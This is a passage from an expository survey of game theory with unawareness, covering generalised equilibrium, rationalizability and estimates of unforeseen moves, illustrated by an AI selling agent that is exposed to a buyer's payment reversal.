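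The paper calls its forest framework significantly simpler than Halpern and Rêgo's. Halpern and Rêgo put information sets into the underlying game, so they need extra conditions to keep the subjective games consistent with those sets. The forest framework also makes it possible to prove that awareness cannot shrink, instead of assuming it. The proof requires that players remember what they knew and did, and that their information sets never lie in a tree with more branches than the one they are really in.

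Adding an opening lottery over the forest's trees does not turn the forest into an ordinary game. In an ordinary game, each of a player's views contains exactly the points where the player has that view. The seller has the same view at the start of both trees, but that view contains only the start of the smaller tree.

Foo and Schipper use the forest to extend Kuhn's theorem, which concerns two ways of describing a player who randomises. A *mixed strategy* draws a complete plan at the outset, while a *behaviour strategy* makes a fresh draw at each information set. In ordinary games, a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy that reaches every point with the same probability. This result still holds with unawareness, which is useful because complete plans make little sense for an agent that may discover new moves during play. An analyst therefore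 loses nothing by using a behaviour strategy to describe a language model that samples its actions turn by turn.

However, the proof requires Nondelusion, the condition that the points a player considers possible include a copy of the point that play has actually reached. In an example from Foo and Schipper where this condition fails, a player cannot conceive of one of the opponent's moves. When the opponent makes that move, the player reaches an information set that, in its own tree, follows one of its own moves, so it believes it made a move that it never made. A plan drawn at the outset can link the player's next move to the imaginary one, but a fresh draw at each move cannot.

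Nondelusion also excludes a case that matters for trading agents. Suppose the buyer has reversed the first payment, and the seller must decide on a second order before the bank reports the reversal. A seller unaware of reversals will assume that the buyer has paid. Halpern and Rêgo's conditions allow this mistaken belief, but Nondelusion does not, because the seller's tree has no copy of the point where the buyer has reversed the payment.

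The second half of Kuhn's theorem, which infers perfect recall when mixed and behavior strategies are interchangeable, holds only if a player's awareness stays constant along every path. This condition rules out any discovery during play. The limitation matters little in practice, since most textbooks state only the first half.

Foo and Schipper also distinguish what a set of strategies *reaches* in a player's own tree from what *occurs* in the largest tree. When the unaware seller ships, the strategies reach ⟨ship, pay⟩ in its tree, but ⟨ship, reverse⟩ occurs in the largest tree, and only that outcome appears in the company's accounts.

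### The analyst has to know the missing move

Halpern and Rêgo describe the modeller as omniscient. Every game model depends on its author having listed the moves, but this is a particular problem when the purpose is to study moves that somebody failed to list. A designer who has never thought of reversals will write a modeller's game with two runs and make both players aware of both runs. Under Halpern and Rêgo's definitions, this is an ordinary game with no unawareness, so nobody could detect the error from the mathematics alone.

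Feinberg proves that each player's view of a game with unawareness is itself a game with unawareness. An analyst's model therefore has the same form as a player's, so nobody can tell from its form whether it is complete. It can correctly describe people who are aware of less than the analyst, but it leaves out whatever the analyst has missed.

After a loss, the analyst knows which move caused it and can write down the underlying game. But the underlying game does not determine the modeller's game, because different patterns of awareness can fit the same events. For example, the payment records are the same whether the buyer exploited the seller's ignorance or reverses every payment without considering the seller.

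Before a loss occurs, the construction is most useful when the designers know more than the agent they deploy. If they know that buyers can reverse payments and suspect that the agent will overlook this, they can correctly write down both the real game and the agent's view of it.

They can also test moves they have only imagined, by adding one to the modeller's game and leaving it out of the agent's. Suppose a buyer falsely claims that two of the five items arrived broken, and reverses $12 of the $30 payment. The seller keeps $18 for goods worth $20 to it, so it loses $2. That is $8 worse than using escrow, whereas a full reversal is $26 worse. An analyst could rank dozens of imagined moves this way, but the ranking would omit any move nobody had imagined.

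Software can do some of the writing. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) used language models to turn a written description of a game into a tree that standard software can solve. Giving a model worked examples alone often failed, particularly when players had hidden information, so they split the task into two stages and added a step that debugs the resulting code. Such a system would make it easier to draw a tree for each imagined move. But a faithful translation contains only the moves in the description, so somebody still has to think of those moves first.

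### Deciding what counts as one move

The trade has four named moves, but a real selling agent exchanges messages, which can contain almost any text. *MINDGAMES* defines the possible actions as all the token sequences a model can produce, and the game's software determines which are valid moves at each point. In its version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents can write anything in the chat phase but must state their decisions in a fixed format.

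Agents often broke such rules. In the final stage of the competition, 50.3 per cent of Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid move, as did 38.6 per cent of games of Codenames, a word-association game, and 8.5 per cent of games of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. The prisoner's dilemma had no errors, probably because its decisions were simple and the software replaced invalid answers with a default move, so the figures depend partly on how the software handled invalid answers.

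*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a stricter rule. The researchers assign one token to each of the two actions in a game and treat every other token as illegal, though they suggest that a second language model could sort the agents' responses if they wrote freely. An agent that makes an illegal move receives a penalty, but if only its opponent makes one, the researchers discard the exchange. This is reasonable in a study of learning within a fixed game, but a company whose buyer has reversed a payment cannot discard the exchange. Discarding these exchanges also means that the agent never learns from an opponent who does something outside the list.

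Another approach is to treat the instruction behind a message as the move. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models schedule meetings, trade fruit and hold debates. They defined a move as an instruction from a short list, such as to sound assertive or submissive, and treated the model's resulting wording as chance. They acknowledge that this way of fitting language to a game "is not unique".

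As a test of whether the moves were recognisable, a separate model had to identify which of three styles of argument a debater had been told to use. It was right for 75 messages out of 100. An analyst classifying a counterparty's messages has a harder task, because there may be no instruction to check the answer against.

Gemp and colleagues also expanded the list of instructions in the fruit-trading game, using a search procedure that tried new ones and kept those that did best against the current equilibrium. This added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" to the original tones. They concede that no such search can cover all of language. The additions are also all tones of voice, and a search over tones would never find a payment reversal, which the buyer arranges with a bank.

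Whether there is any unawareness to model can depend on how the analyst groups messages and actions. If "the buyer responds" is a single move that covers both paying and reversing, the seller knows every move and is only wrong about what this one will lead to. If every possible text is a separate move, the seller may still count as aware of them all because it can read any text, although it has no idea what some of them lead to. The reversal appears as a move the seller is unaware of only when the analyst groups actions by their consequences.

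However, grouping moves only by the money transferred is too coarse. The messages "Payment sent" and "Payment sent, and our bank allows disputes for 120 days" may accompany the same transfer, but the second could make the seller aware that payments can be reversed. An analyst using an ordinary game might safely merge the two if the seller already knew about disputes, but in an augmented game they must be separate moves whenever they leave the seller with different levels of awareness.

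A selling agent may also make a move that is missing from its own view of the game, for example by answering "that works for us" to a long message with a waiver of escrow buried in it. Both frameworks allow players to choose only moves they are aware of. Foo and Schipper defend this as part of what it means to choose intentionally, but they also mention a fighter pilot who presses the wrong button in a dogfight without realising it, and leave such cases to future research.

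## Working out what each player will do

The model of the trade now contains the real game and the game that each player believes it is in, so the analyst can start predicting moves. In an ordinary game, this means finding strategies that are best responses to one another. But the seller is unaware that a buyer could reverse a payment, so it responds to an imagined buyer who can't. The solution must therefore include a strategy for the imagined buyer as well as one for the real buyer.

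### One strategy for each view of the game

Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate *local strategy* for every game it might believe in. Player i's local strategy for a game Γ′ is what i does whenever it believes Γ′ is the true game. It assigns a move, or probabilities over moves, to each decision point where F returns Γ′, and it can use only moves that i believes it has there. If F returns the same information set at two points, the player must act the same way at both, because it cannot tell them apart.

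The first version of the trade has three local strategies. The buyer has one for the modeller's game Γᵐ and one for the smaller game Γˢ. The seller has one only for Γˢ, because it never believes the game is Γᵐ.

Let σ* be a full set of local strategies, and let EUᵢ(Γ′, σ*) be player i's expected payoff if Γ′ is the true game and everybody follows σ*. Then σ* is a *generalised Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i, every game Γ′ that i believes in somewhere in the model, and every alternative local strategy s for that game,

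EUᵢ(Γ′, σ*) ≥ EUᵢ(Γ′, σ*[s])

where σ*[s] is what σ* becomes when i switches to s in Γ′ and nothing else changes.

The payoffs on both sides of the inequality come from the game the player believes is being played. A strategy can therefore satisfy the condition and still produce a loss in the modeller's game. If every player is aware of every move and they all know this, there is only one game, and the definition reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium.

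### Why a player with two views counts as two agents

Only one local strategy changes at a time in the inequality. A seller that believes in Γˢ and the same seller after it has discovered reversals therefore count as separate agents, each doing its best in the game it believes it is playing. Halpern and Rêgo justify this on the grounds that a player who discovers a move cannot change what it did before. It also could not have prepared for the discovery, because it never expected its view of the game to change.

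Suppose the seller handles two orders, and the bank reports the first reversal before the second order arrives. At first, the seller plans to ship both times. It can't add "unless a buyer reverses a payment" because it has no concept of a reversal. When the bank's report arrives, the seller chooses a new strategy for a larger game, with the first $20 already lost. Halpern and Rêgo do not require the new strategy to resemble the old one, since one discovery may change everything the player wants to do.

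The same point undermines a common defence of Nash equilibrium, in which each player writes a computer program to play the whole game and then leaves. Nobody can change the program afterwards, so a threat is believable even if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* argues that this defence fails when awareness can grow, because a player who discovers new moves has to write a new program and can then drop the threat. If a trading agent can discover a move in the middle of a sale and reconsider, it is not the fixed program that the defence assumes, even though the company that deployed it has installed a program and left.

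Heifetz and colleagues likewise treat a strategy as a list of answers, not as a plan made in advance. Each answer gives what the player would do if it considered certain points of a certain tree possible. Some answers describe only what another player expects. In the trade example, no real buyer ever acts on the local strategy "pay" for Γˢ, but the seller ships because it expects the buyer to pay.

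### Solving Halpern and Rêgo's example

In Halpern and Rêgo's opening example, A can stop, which gives each player 1, or pass to B. B then has an ordinary move, which gives A 0 and B 2, and a better move, which gives A 2 and B 3. Suppose both players know all the moves, but A thinks there is a probability p that B is unaware of the better one. If B is aware of it, B knows that A has this doubt.

There are four local strategies to find:

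- An unaware B can only make the ordinary move.
- The A that an unaware B imagines expects the ordinary move, so it stops and gets 1 instead of 0.
- An aware B makes the better move, for 3 instead of 2.
- The real A expects 0 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 − 2p, from passing, and 1 from stopping. It passes if p is below 1/2 and stops if p is above 1/2.

B is in fact aware, so the players get 2 and 3 if p is below 1/2. If p is above 1/2, each gets 1, even though both know about the better outcome.

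Another generalised Nash equilibrium exists for every value of p. In it, B plans to make the ordinary move even when aware of the better one, and A stops. A is right to stop, since passing would bring 0. B's plan also satisfies the inequality, because B never gets a turn and so loses nothing by it. The plan is an empty threat, since an aware B who did get a turn would make the better move.

*Sequential equilibrium* removes such threats by requiring a best response at every information set, including those that play never reaches. The player also needs beliefs about where it is in the game, even at a point it did not expect to reach. In a standard game, these beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs it would have if every player had a small chance of making each move it did not plan, as that chance shrinks to zero. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* applies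 the same requirement within each game that a player believes is being played. An aware B must then plan its better move, so A's choice depends only on whether p is below 1/2.

### Solving the trade

When the seller is unaware of reversals, the trade has exactly one generalised Nash equilibrium:

| Who acts | Game it believes in | Local strategy | Payoff it expects ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Γˢ | Ship | 10 |
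| Buyer | Γᵐ | Reverse | 40 |
| Buyer, as the seller imagines it | Γˢ | Pay | 10 |

The seller ships because escrow would bring only 6 in Γˢ. In Γᵐ, where the real buyer reverses, it loses 20.

In the second version, the seller knows about reversals and thinks there is a probability r that the buyer does not. An unaware buyer pays and an aware one reverses, so the seller expects shipping to bring

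10r − 20(1 − r) = 30r − 20

Shipping beats the $6 from escrow only if r is above 13/15, or about 87 per cent. A seller that thinks the buyer is 60 per cent likely to be unaware should use escrow, because shipping would lose $2 on average. A seller that puts r at 90 per cent expects to gain $7 from shipping, so it ships. In this version the buyer does know about reversals, so the seller loses $20, just as the unaware seller did.

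No empty threat can change the seller's choice here, because reversing is the worst thing a buyer can do to a seller that ships, and an aware buyer wants to reverse anyway. If r is above 13/15, the seller ships even if it expects every aware buyer to reverse. If r is below 13/15, the seller uses escrow in every generalised Nash equilibrium, and sequential equilibrium only determines what the buyer would have done after a shipment.

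The break-even value is the same as for the seller who was unsure whether buyers were honest, because in both cases at most 2/15 of buyers can be ones who would reverse. But an unaware buyer may learn how to reverse from a clause about disputed charges, whereas an honest buyer can read it and still pay. Buyers can also manipulate the estimate of r. An aware buyer gets $40 if the seller ships and $18 under escrow, so it gains $22 by seeming naive enough for the seller to ship.

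Being underestimated can also hurt a player. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* gives an example in which player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 is unaware of one of player 1's moves. In the only generalised sequential equilibrium, player 1 gets −10 and player 2 gets −1. If player 2 could show that she knows about the move, player 1 would choose differently and both would get 1. But if she got 3 instead of −1 in that equilibrium, she would do better to leave player 1 mistaken. A designer should therefore check the payoffs before deciding whether an agent should reveal what it knows.

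### Why there is always an equilibrium

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with unawareness has at least one generalised Nash equilibrium. Their proof glues all the augmented games together into one standard game:

- Nature opens by choosing one of the augmented games, each with some positive probability.
- Play continues in the chosen game, without any run that needs a move which the player making it is unaware of.
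- There is a separate player for each pair of an original player and a game that this player believes in. At each decision point, F determines which of them moves.
- Decision points where a player has the same view, according to F, form a single information set.
- The player for the pair (i, Γ′) receives i's payoff if nature chose Γ′, and 0 if nature chose any other game.

Because of the last rule, each pair's payoff depends only on what happens in the game it believes in. Nature's odds multiply all of a pair's possible gains by the same positive number, so they do not affect which strategy is best. A set of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the glued game exactly when the matching local strategies are a generalised Nash equilibrium of the original.

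For the first version of the trade, the glued game has three players and five runs, three from Γᵐ and two from Γˢ. Suppose nature chooses each game with probability 1/2. The seller's player moves at the start of both games without knowing which one nature chose. Shipping gives it a payoff of 10 in Γˢ and 0 in Γᵐ, for an average of 5, while escrow gives it an average of 3. No player's payoff includes the seller's loss of 20 in Γᵐ, because no seller in the model believes the game is Γᵐ. The analyst has to read that loss off the tree of Γᵐ afterwards.

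The glued game has a Nash equilibrium even when it has infinitely many players, because each player has finitely many strategies and a payoff that depends on finitely many other players. Not all games with infinitely many players have one.

The proof must be changed to work for sequential equilibrium. In the glued game, a player who gets an unexpected turn might believe that nature chose a game other than that player's own. The player's payoff in that other game is 0 whatever it does, so any move is a best response. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player can also escape. An aware second player who did not expect a turn could then cooperate, although defecting is always better in the game that player believes in. The paper restricts each player's beliefs to points in that player's own game and proves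 that an equilibrium with this restriction always exists.

### How much there is to compute

An analyst can solve a game with unawareness by giving the glued game to software for standard games, but the size of the glued game makes this difficult. When the seller doubts what the buyer knows, even this small trade needs four players and ten runs. Halpern and Rêgo leave open whether efficient methods exist for useful special cases.

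In the first version of the trade, everyone in Γˢ believes the game is Γˢ, so the analyst can solve it as an ordinary game and then carry the seller's choice over to Γᵐ. In the second version, the seller in Γᵐ believes the game is Γᵈ, while the aware buyer in Γᵈ believes it is Γᵐ, so the analyst has to find mutually consistent strategies for the two games.

Feinberg identifies each view with a chain of players, such as the seller's view of the buyer's view. A player's view of its own view adds nothing, so n players have n(n − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ chains of length k. Two players have two chains of each length, while ten players have 10 of length one, 90 of length two and 810 of length three, for a total of 910. In games with several turns, the chains run through decision points instead of players, so there can be many more.

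Many of these views may coincide, but Feinberg constructs a game with three players, only one of whom has more than one move, in which infinitely many views differ. He proves that there are finitely many different views if no player credits another with awareness the other lacks, and if the same holds for what players think about each other's views. The unaware seller meets this condition, but a seller that overestimates a buyer's awareness does not.

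Cutting off the layers of belief to save work can change the predicted outcome. In Feinberg's example, Alice and Bob play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets −1. Both know they can defect, but each thinks the other has never thought of it and would learn of it from seeing a defection. Each therefore cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, expecting 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Because both defect in the tenth round, each gets 18. Standard theory predicts defection in every round and a total of 0.

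With one more layer of beliefs, each player knows that the other can defect, but thinks that the other believes them to be unaware of this. Each expects the other to defect only in round ten, and so defects first, in round nine. Cooperation now lasts eight rounds, and each player gets 16.

Trencsenyi and colleagues limit their account of hypergames to three levels, partly to keep the models tractable and partly because people seldom reason beyond that. The second reason is based on evidence about people, so it does not justify the same limit for AI agents.

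### What the other solution concepts add

The concepts give different answers in Feinberg's other example of Alice and Bob, in which each chooses one of three moves without seeing the other's choice. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 | Bob: b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: a1 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alice: a2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Alice: a3 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

In this game, Alice and Bob both know every move, but Alice wrongly thinks Bob has never heard of her third move, a3. The smaller game without a3 has an equilibrium at a1 and b2. If Alice therefore expects Bob to play b2, she plays a3. Bob foresees this and plays b3, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1.

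The smaller game also has an equilibrium at a2 and b1. If Alice expects b1, her best response is a2, and Bob's best response to a2 is b1, so each gets 2. Her mistake about Bob then makes no difference. Both outcomes are generalised Nash equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one Alice will expect.

**Feinberg's extended Nash equilibrium** also produces these two outcomes. It requires best responses at every view. It also requires that if two views contain the same game and the same beliefs about everyone else's views, they contain the same predicted strategies.

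Suppose that in Heifetz and colleagues' concert example, only the Bach and Stravinsky concerts exist, and Rosa and Carl both know everything about the game. Rosa goes to Bach because she expects Carl there, and Carl goes to Stravinsky because he expects Rosa there, so both get 0. Feinberg's condition rules this out because the two have the same view of the game but predict different behaviour.

Halpern and Rêgo's definition can allow it if the analyst puts Rosa and Carl in separate subjective games, one in which everyone expects Bach and one in which everyone expects Stravinsky. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* proves more generally that, in games where everyone moves once and at the same time, any combination of *rationalizable* strategies is part of a generalised Nash equilibrium for some set of subjective games, even if every player is aware of every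 move. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where that belief includes only strategies that are themselves best responses to such beliefs, and so on. The predictions of generalised Nash equilibrium therefore depend heavily on how the analyst has written F.

**Rationalizability** can also serve as a solution concept by itself. The analyst deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief, then repeats this with the remaining strategies until no more can be deleted. In Alice and Bob's game, this leaves her with a2 and a3 and him with b1 and b3, in any combination. Besides the two equilibrium outcomes, Alice may choose a2 while Bob guards against a3, for payoffs of 2 and 1, or she may choose a3 while he expects a2, for payoffs of 1 and 0.

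In games with several turns, Heifetz and colleagues add that players should look for the most rational explanation of what the others have done. When Rosa keeps her car, Carl uses this reasoning to work out that she is going to Bach. The method also gives a prediction after each round of deletion, so an analyst can use it for players who reason only a few steps ahead. When the seller is unsure what the buyer knows, the analyst needs one round to show that an aware buyer will reverse and a second to predict what the seller will do.

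For games in which everyone moves once, Feinberg translates unawareness into a Harsanyi game of incomplete information. He gives each view its own state and assigns an infinitely negative payoff to moves missing from that view. The equilibria of the translated game match the strategies that are rationalizable under unawareness. Extended Nash equilibrium can rule out some of these strategies, and it corresponds to no known solution concept for Harsanyi games, so the translation does not make the model with unawareness redundant.

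As Halpern and Rêgo describe it, Jing Li's consistency requirement, from an unpublished 2006 paper on dynamic games with unawareness, says that a player's local strategies must choose the same action at the same point in two games if the player is aware of the same moves of its own there. This gives the analyst a reason to expect a player who discovers only other people's moves to keep acting as before. But Bob has the same three moves whether or not he knows about a3, so the requirement would force him to ignore what he knows about Alice's plan. The only remaining outcome would then be the one in which each player gets 2.

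The requirement causes more trouble in the trade, where a seller has the same two moves whether or not it knows about reversals and so would have to make the same choice in both cases. The unaware seller's best response is to ship, and if r is below 13/15, the aware seller's is to use escrow. No set of strategies can then satisfy both the requirement and the inequality. The requirement is a poor fit for this problem because it doesn't allow for the possibility that a seller may change what it does after learning what a buyer can do.

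Trencsenyi and colleagues define a **hypergame Nash equilibrium** as a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. For Alice and Bob, a2 and b1 form such an equilibrium. The trade with the unaware seller has none, because the seller ships in the only equilibrium of Γˢ and uses escrow in every equilibrium of Γᵐ. A hypergame Nash equilibrium would surprise nobody, so finding one can show that a misperception is harmless, but the concept gives no prediction for the reversal.

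| Solution concept | Trade with the unaware seller | Payoffs to Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Nash or sequential equilibrium | Ship, reverse | 2, 2 or 0, 1 |
| Feinberg's extended equilibrium | Ship, reverse | 2, 2 or 0, 1 |
| Li's requirement added | Ship, reverse | 2, 2 |
| Rationalizability | Ship, reverse | 2, 2 or 0, 1 or 2, 1 or 1, 0 |
| Hypergame Nash equilibrium | None | 2, 2 |

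### Which concept suits a first meeting

Two AI agents meeting for the first time have no shared history from which to predict each other's moves. Whether equilibrium is a sensible prediction therefore depends on what other reason there is to expect them to play one.

*Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* considers three reasons, one of which is that if there is only one equilibrium, each player can work out the part of it that involves moves it knows. This applies to the trade, where the unaware seller can solve Γˢ alone. Alice cannot use this reasoning to work out whether to expect b1 or b2.

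Another reason is that players may learn an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. This reason fails under unawareness because play can reveal new moves, which changes the game, as the seller's first reversal would.

In the remaining argument, there is a large population for each kind of player at each awareness level, and members meet at random and play once. If the populations already follow an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from it. Thousands of copies of a trading agent with no memory of earlier sales would roughly fit this description. But the argument only explains why an established equilibrium would last, so it doesn't apply to two strangers who have not established one.

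Heifetz and colleagues prefer rationalizability for this reason. They see an equilibrium as the end point of learning or as an agreement made beforehand, and find neither plausible just after a player's view of the game has changed. Francetich and Schipper (2025) make the same case in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* about novel situations, for which people typically have no convention to follow.

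Their application shows that rationalizability can still give definite answers. A principal wants to buy from a supplier whose costs are private, and is unaware of some cost levels the supplier might have. The supplier can mention additional levels before she offers a menu of contracts. If she is unaware only of high costs, every supplier with such costs mentions them, because otherwise none of her contracts would suit it. If she is unaware only of low costs, no supplier mentions them, because she would then offer worse terms.

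To reach these results, Francetich and Schipper had to restrict what the principal may believe about costs. They also had to set the possible costs so that the supplier would never be indifferent between two contracts. Standard contract theory assumes that an indifferent supplier picks the contract the principal wants, but rationalizability does not justify that assumption.

Rationalizability is therefore the better starting point when agents meet for the first time. An analyst who wants to narrow the predictions to an equilibrium needs a reason to think the agents share expectations, such as a platform rule both have read or long training against each other. Without shared expectations, each player can guess wrongly about what the other expects, which is how the extra outcomes for Alice and Bob arise.

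Looking for rational explanations of an opponent's moves requires more caution when the opponent is an AI agent. An agent that makes a surprising move may have a clever plan, or it may have misread a message. All of these concepts assume that players choose best responses, which an AI agent may fail to do, but this one also has players draw conclusions from each other's rationality. A seller that looks for a strategy behind a counterparty's random error could make a worse prediction than one that ignores the error.

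In the trade, equilibrium and rationalizability give the same prediction. Once the analyst has specified what each side is aware of, and r if the seller is in doubt, each player has one best choice, except when r is exactly 13/15. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on how accurately the analyst has specified each side's awareness.

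## Allowing for moves that nobody can name

A seller can distrust a buyer without knowing exactly what to fear. In the versions of the trade so far, the seller either knew about reversals or had no idea that its view of the game was incomplete. *Awareness of unawareness*, the belief that there are moves one cannot name, lies between the two. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a country at war that cannot conceive of its enemy's new technology but may seek peace because it believes the enemy has some move it hasn't thought of. Similarly, someone may put off a decision because they expect to think of more options.

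### A placeholder in the game tree

Halpern and Rêgo represent such a player by adding *virtual moves* to its subjective game. A virtual move stands for a move that the player suspects exists but cannot describe. After a shipment, for example, the buyer might have two moves in the seller's tree, "pay" and "something else". The seller fills in whatever it believes would follow "something else". If it has no idea, the tree ends there with a payoff for each player.

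The placeholder may match no real move, or it may match one with very different consequences. Two placeholders can also stand for the same move. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) gives an example in which a player suspects "something" and "another thing", but both are the same action. The modeller's game has no virtual moves, because the modeller knows every real one.

The seller still cannot believe that the buyer knows about reversals, but it can now believe that the buyer knows about "something else". The definitions of local strategies and generalised Nash equilibrium do not change, and Halpern and Rêgo prove that an equilibrium still always exists. Players can also include virtual moves of their own if they expect to discover new options later. Because that expectation is part of the player's tree, the player can still do no better than a best response within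 it.

### Looking only a few moves ahead

Halpern and Rêgo compare their method to chess programs, which search the game tree to a certain depth and then assign a value to the position reached. The payoffs after a virtual move are the same kind of valuation. They consider this a much more reasonable description of chess than the complete tree, which no player can search.

*Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) works out this kind of limited lookahead in detail. In its chess example, Black has a king and a pawn against White's king and two pawns. Black looks two moves ahead and wants more material, so it pushes its pawn towards promotion. White's king then advances, and Black's only legal move is to promote the pawn to a queen. White then checkmates Black with a pawn move.

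Their model adds a *sight function* and a *priority sequence* to an ordinary game. The sight function gives the finite set of continuations that a player can see at each decision point. The priority sequence ranks properties of positions, for example placing checkmate above a draw and a draw above extra material. When comparing two positions, a player finds the highest-ranked property that only one of them has and prefers the position that has it.

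At each turn, the player solves the visible part of the game by backward induction, working from the last visible positions back to the present one. It makes only the first move of that solution, and the next player then does the same with the part it can see. Grossi and Turrini prove that this procedure always has a solution. They also prove that games with short sight are a special case of Halpern and Rêgo's most general model, in which players may disagree about what the underlying game is.

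A selling agent might plan only as far as its own shipment. It would then have to value a position in which the goods have gone and the buyer owes $30. Suppose buyers paid 95 of its last 100 invoices, earning it $10 each, and the other five sales each lost $20. The position is then worth 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $20 = $8.50 on average. The agent can use this figure without knowing how the five sales lost money.

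Grossi and Turrini's model cannot represent this calculation because it has no probabilities, and its priority sequences rank positions without measuring how much better one is than another. The model also assumes that each player predicts opponents by considering only what that player can see, and that everyone knows everyone else's ranking. Grossi and Turrini leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

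The comparison with chess is also limited, because a programmer can test a chess program's valuation of a position by playing on from it, which is impossible with "something else". *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* takes the payoff from such an ending as given and offers no theory of how a player should value it.

### When a suspicious seller should ship

Suppose the seller thinks there is a probability q that the buyer has some unnamed harmful move, which would leave the seller with a gain of v. Otherwise, the buyer pays. Escrow still brings 6, so the seller should ship if

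10(1 − q) + qv > 6, which means q < 4/(10 − v)

| Seller's gain after the unnamed move (v) | A move that would have this effect | Ship only if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | The buyer gets back half of the $30 | 4/15, or about 0.27 |
| −20 | The buyer gets back all of the $30 | 4/30, or about 0.13 |
| −40 | The buyer gets back the $30 and takes another $20 | 4/50, or 0.08 |

The limit for v = −20 is 2/15, the same as for a seller who knows about reversals and is unsure whether the buyer is an opportunist. A seller therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the damage, but it does not need to know what the move is. If q is 0.2 and the seller sets v at −5, it expects 7 from shipping, so it ships, and it loses 20 if the unnamed move turns out to be a reversal. If it had set v at −20, it would have expected only 4 and used escrow.

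If the model listed "something else" next to "pay" as one of the buyer's options, without an opening move by nature, the seller would have to decide what the buyer would gain from it. If the seller assumes that the buyer would get 40 instead of 10, the buyer's best response is to make the unnamed move every time. The seller then expects v for certain and uses escrow whenever v is below 6, however small its suspicion was. If the seller assumes that the buyer would get less than 10, the buyer never makes the move and the suspicion has no effect. An equilibrium can give the move a probability between 0 and 1 only if the buyer is indifferent between the two options, and that probability need not match the seller's doubt.

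The seller's main doubt is whether the buyer has such a move. The model can represent this in the same way as the seller's earlier doubt about what the buyer knows. Nature first gives the buyer the unnamed move with probability q, and the seller chooses without seeing the result. The assumption that the buyer gains from the move is then harmless, because it only ensures that a buyer who has the move will use it. If some buyers are too honest to use it, q should be the probability that a buyer has the move and is willing to use it.

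### Estimating the chance of an unnamed move

The analyst still needs a value for q. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, begin with a negative result. In their logical model, a player believes whatever is true throughout the game it perceives. It is aware of everything in that game, so it can never believe that it is unaware of anything. They conclude that such a belief has to come from induction, and describe two forms:

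- **From the past:** someone who has repeatedly discovered unforeseen possibilities has reason to expect more of them.
- **From other people:** someone who can see that others have overlooked something has reason to think that they have too. In the earlier example of a firm's shares, the owner knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, and could infer that the owner may be missing something as well.

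This reasoning gives no number for q. Grant and Quiggin use it to support rules of thumb, such as refusing to trade when the other side may know something that would make the trade a loss. In the running example, the seller would never ship on invoice. This rule protects the seller whichever harmful move the buyer has in mind, but it costs $4 on each order from a buyer who would have paid. Escrow could have unforeseen problems too, and a seller that applied the rule to everything would sell nothing. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that such reasoning can be paralysing.

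Grant and Quiggin therefore add a "Small World Principle", which allows a player to assume that it has thought of everything relevant when the rest of the game looks simple enough. This principle is dangerous for the unaware seller, because the only move it can see after a shipment is "pay", so the rest of the game looks very simple. Under Grant and Quiggin's conditions, a game never looks more complex to a player who is aware of less of it, so ignorance makes the principle easier to satisfy. They accept that the principle cannot prevent every surprise.

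Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules that do produce a number. They come from statistical work on problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a new species. If someone has made T observations and seen k different kinds of outcome, the probability that the next outcome will be of a new kind is

(αk + θ)/(T + θ)

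The number θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much past novelties raise the expectation of more. Schipper shows which patterns of choice between bets correspond to this rule, so an analyst can infer a person's α and θ from their choices. Both numbers describe the person's beliefs and need not match how often new things happen.

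Suppose a seller has made 30 sales and uses α = 0.5 and θ = 1. If the sales have ended in four different ways, such as prompt payment and late payment, the chance that the next sale ends in a new way is 3/31, or about 10 per cent. If they have ended in ten different ways, it is 6/31, or about 19 per cent. With v at −20, the seller would ship in the first case and use escrow in the second. But some new endings may be harmless, so these figures are upper limits on q, and the seller also needs to estimate what share of new endings do damage.

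A surprise raises the estimated probability of another only if α is greater than that estimate was beforehand. In the oldest version of the rule, which Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, α is 0 and θ is 1, so the probability after 30 sales is 1/31 however many surprises there have been. A seller using De Morgan's rule would therefore consider a new surprise slightly less likely just after having one.

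The rules Schipper studies also assume that the order of observations does not matter, so a familiar outcome followed by a new one must be as likely as the reverse. This is plausible when each observation comes about in the same way, as when a biologist sets the same trap every night, but not when a buyer pays for 30 small orders to look safe and then makes the harmful move on a large one. Under De Morgan's rule, the seller's estimate of the chance of a new move would be at its lowest just before the loss.

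Counting over many buyers avoids this problem but creates another, because buyers with a harmful move will seek out sellers who ship on invoice. Suppose that 5 per cent of buyers have such a move and each of them places three times as many orders as an ordinary buyer. They account for 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), or 13.6 per cent, of the orders. That is just above the limit for v = −20, so a seller that based q on the share of buyers would ship on invoice when it should use escrow.

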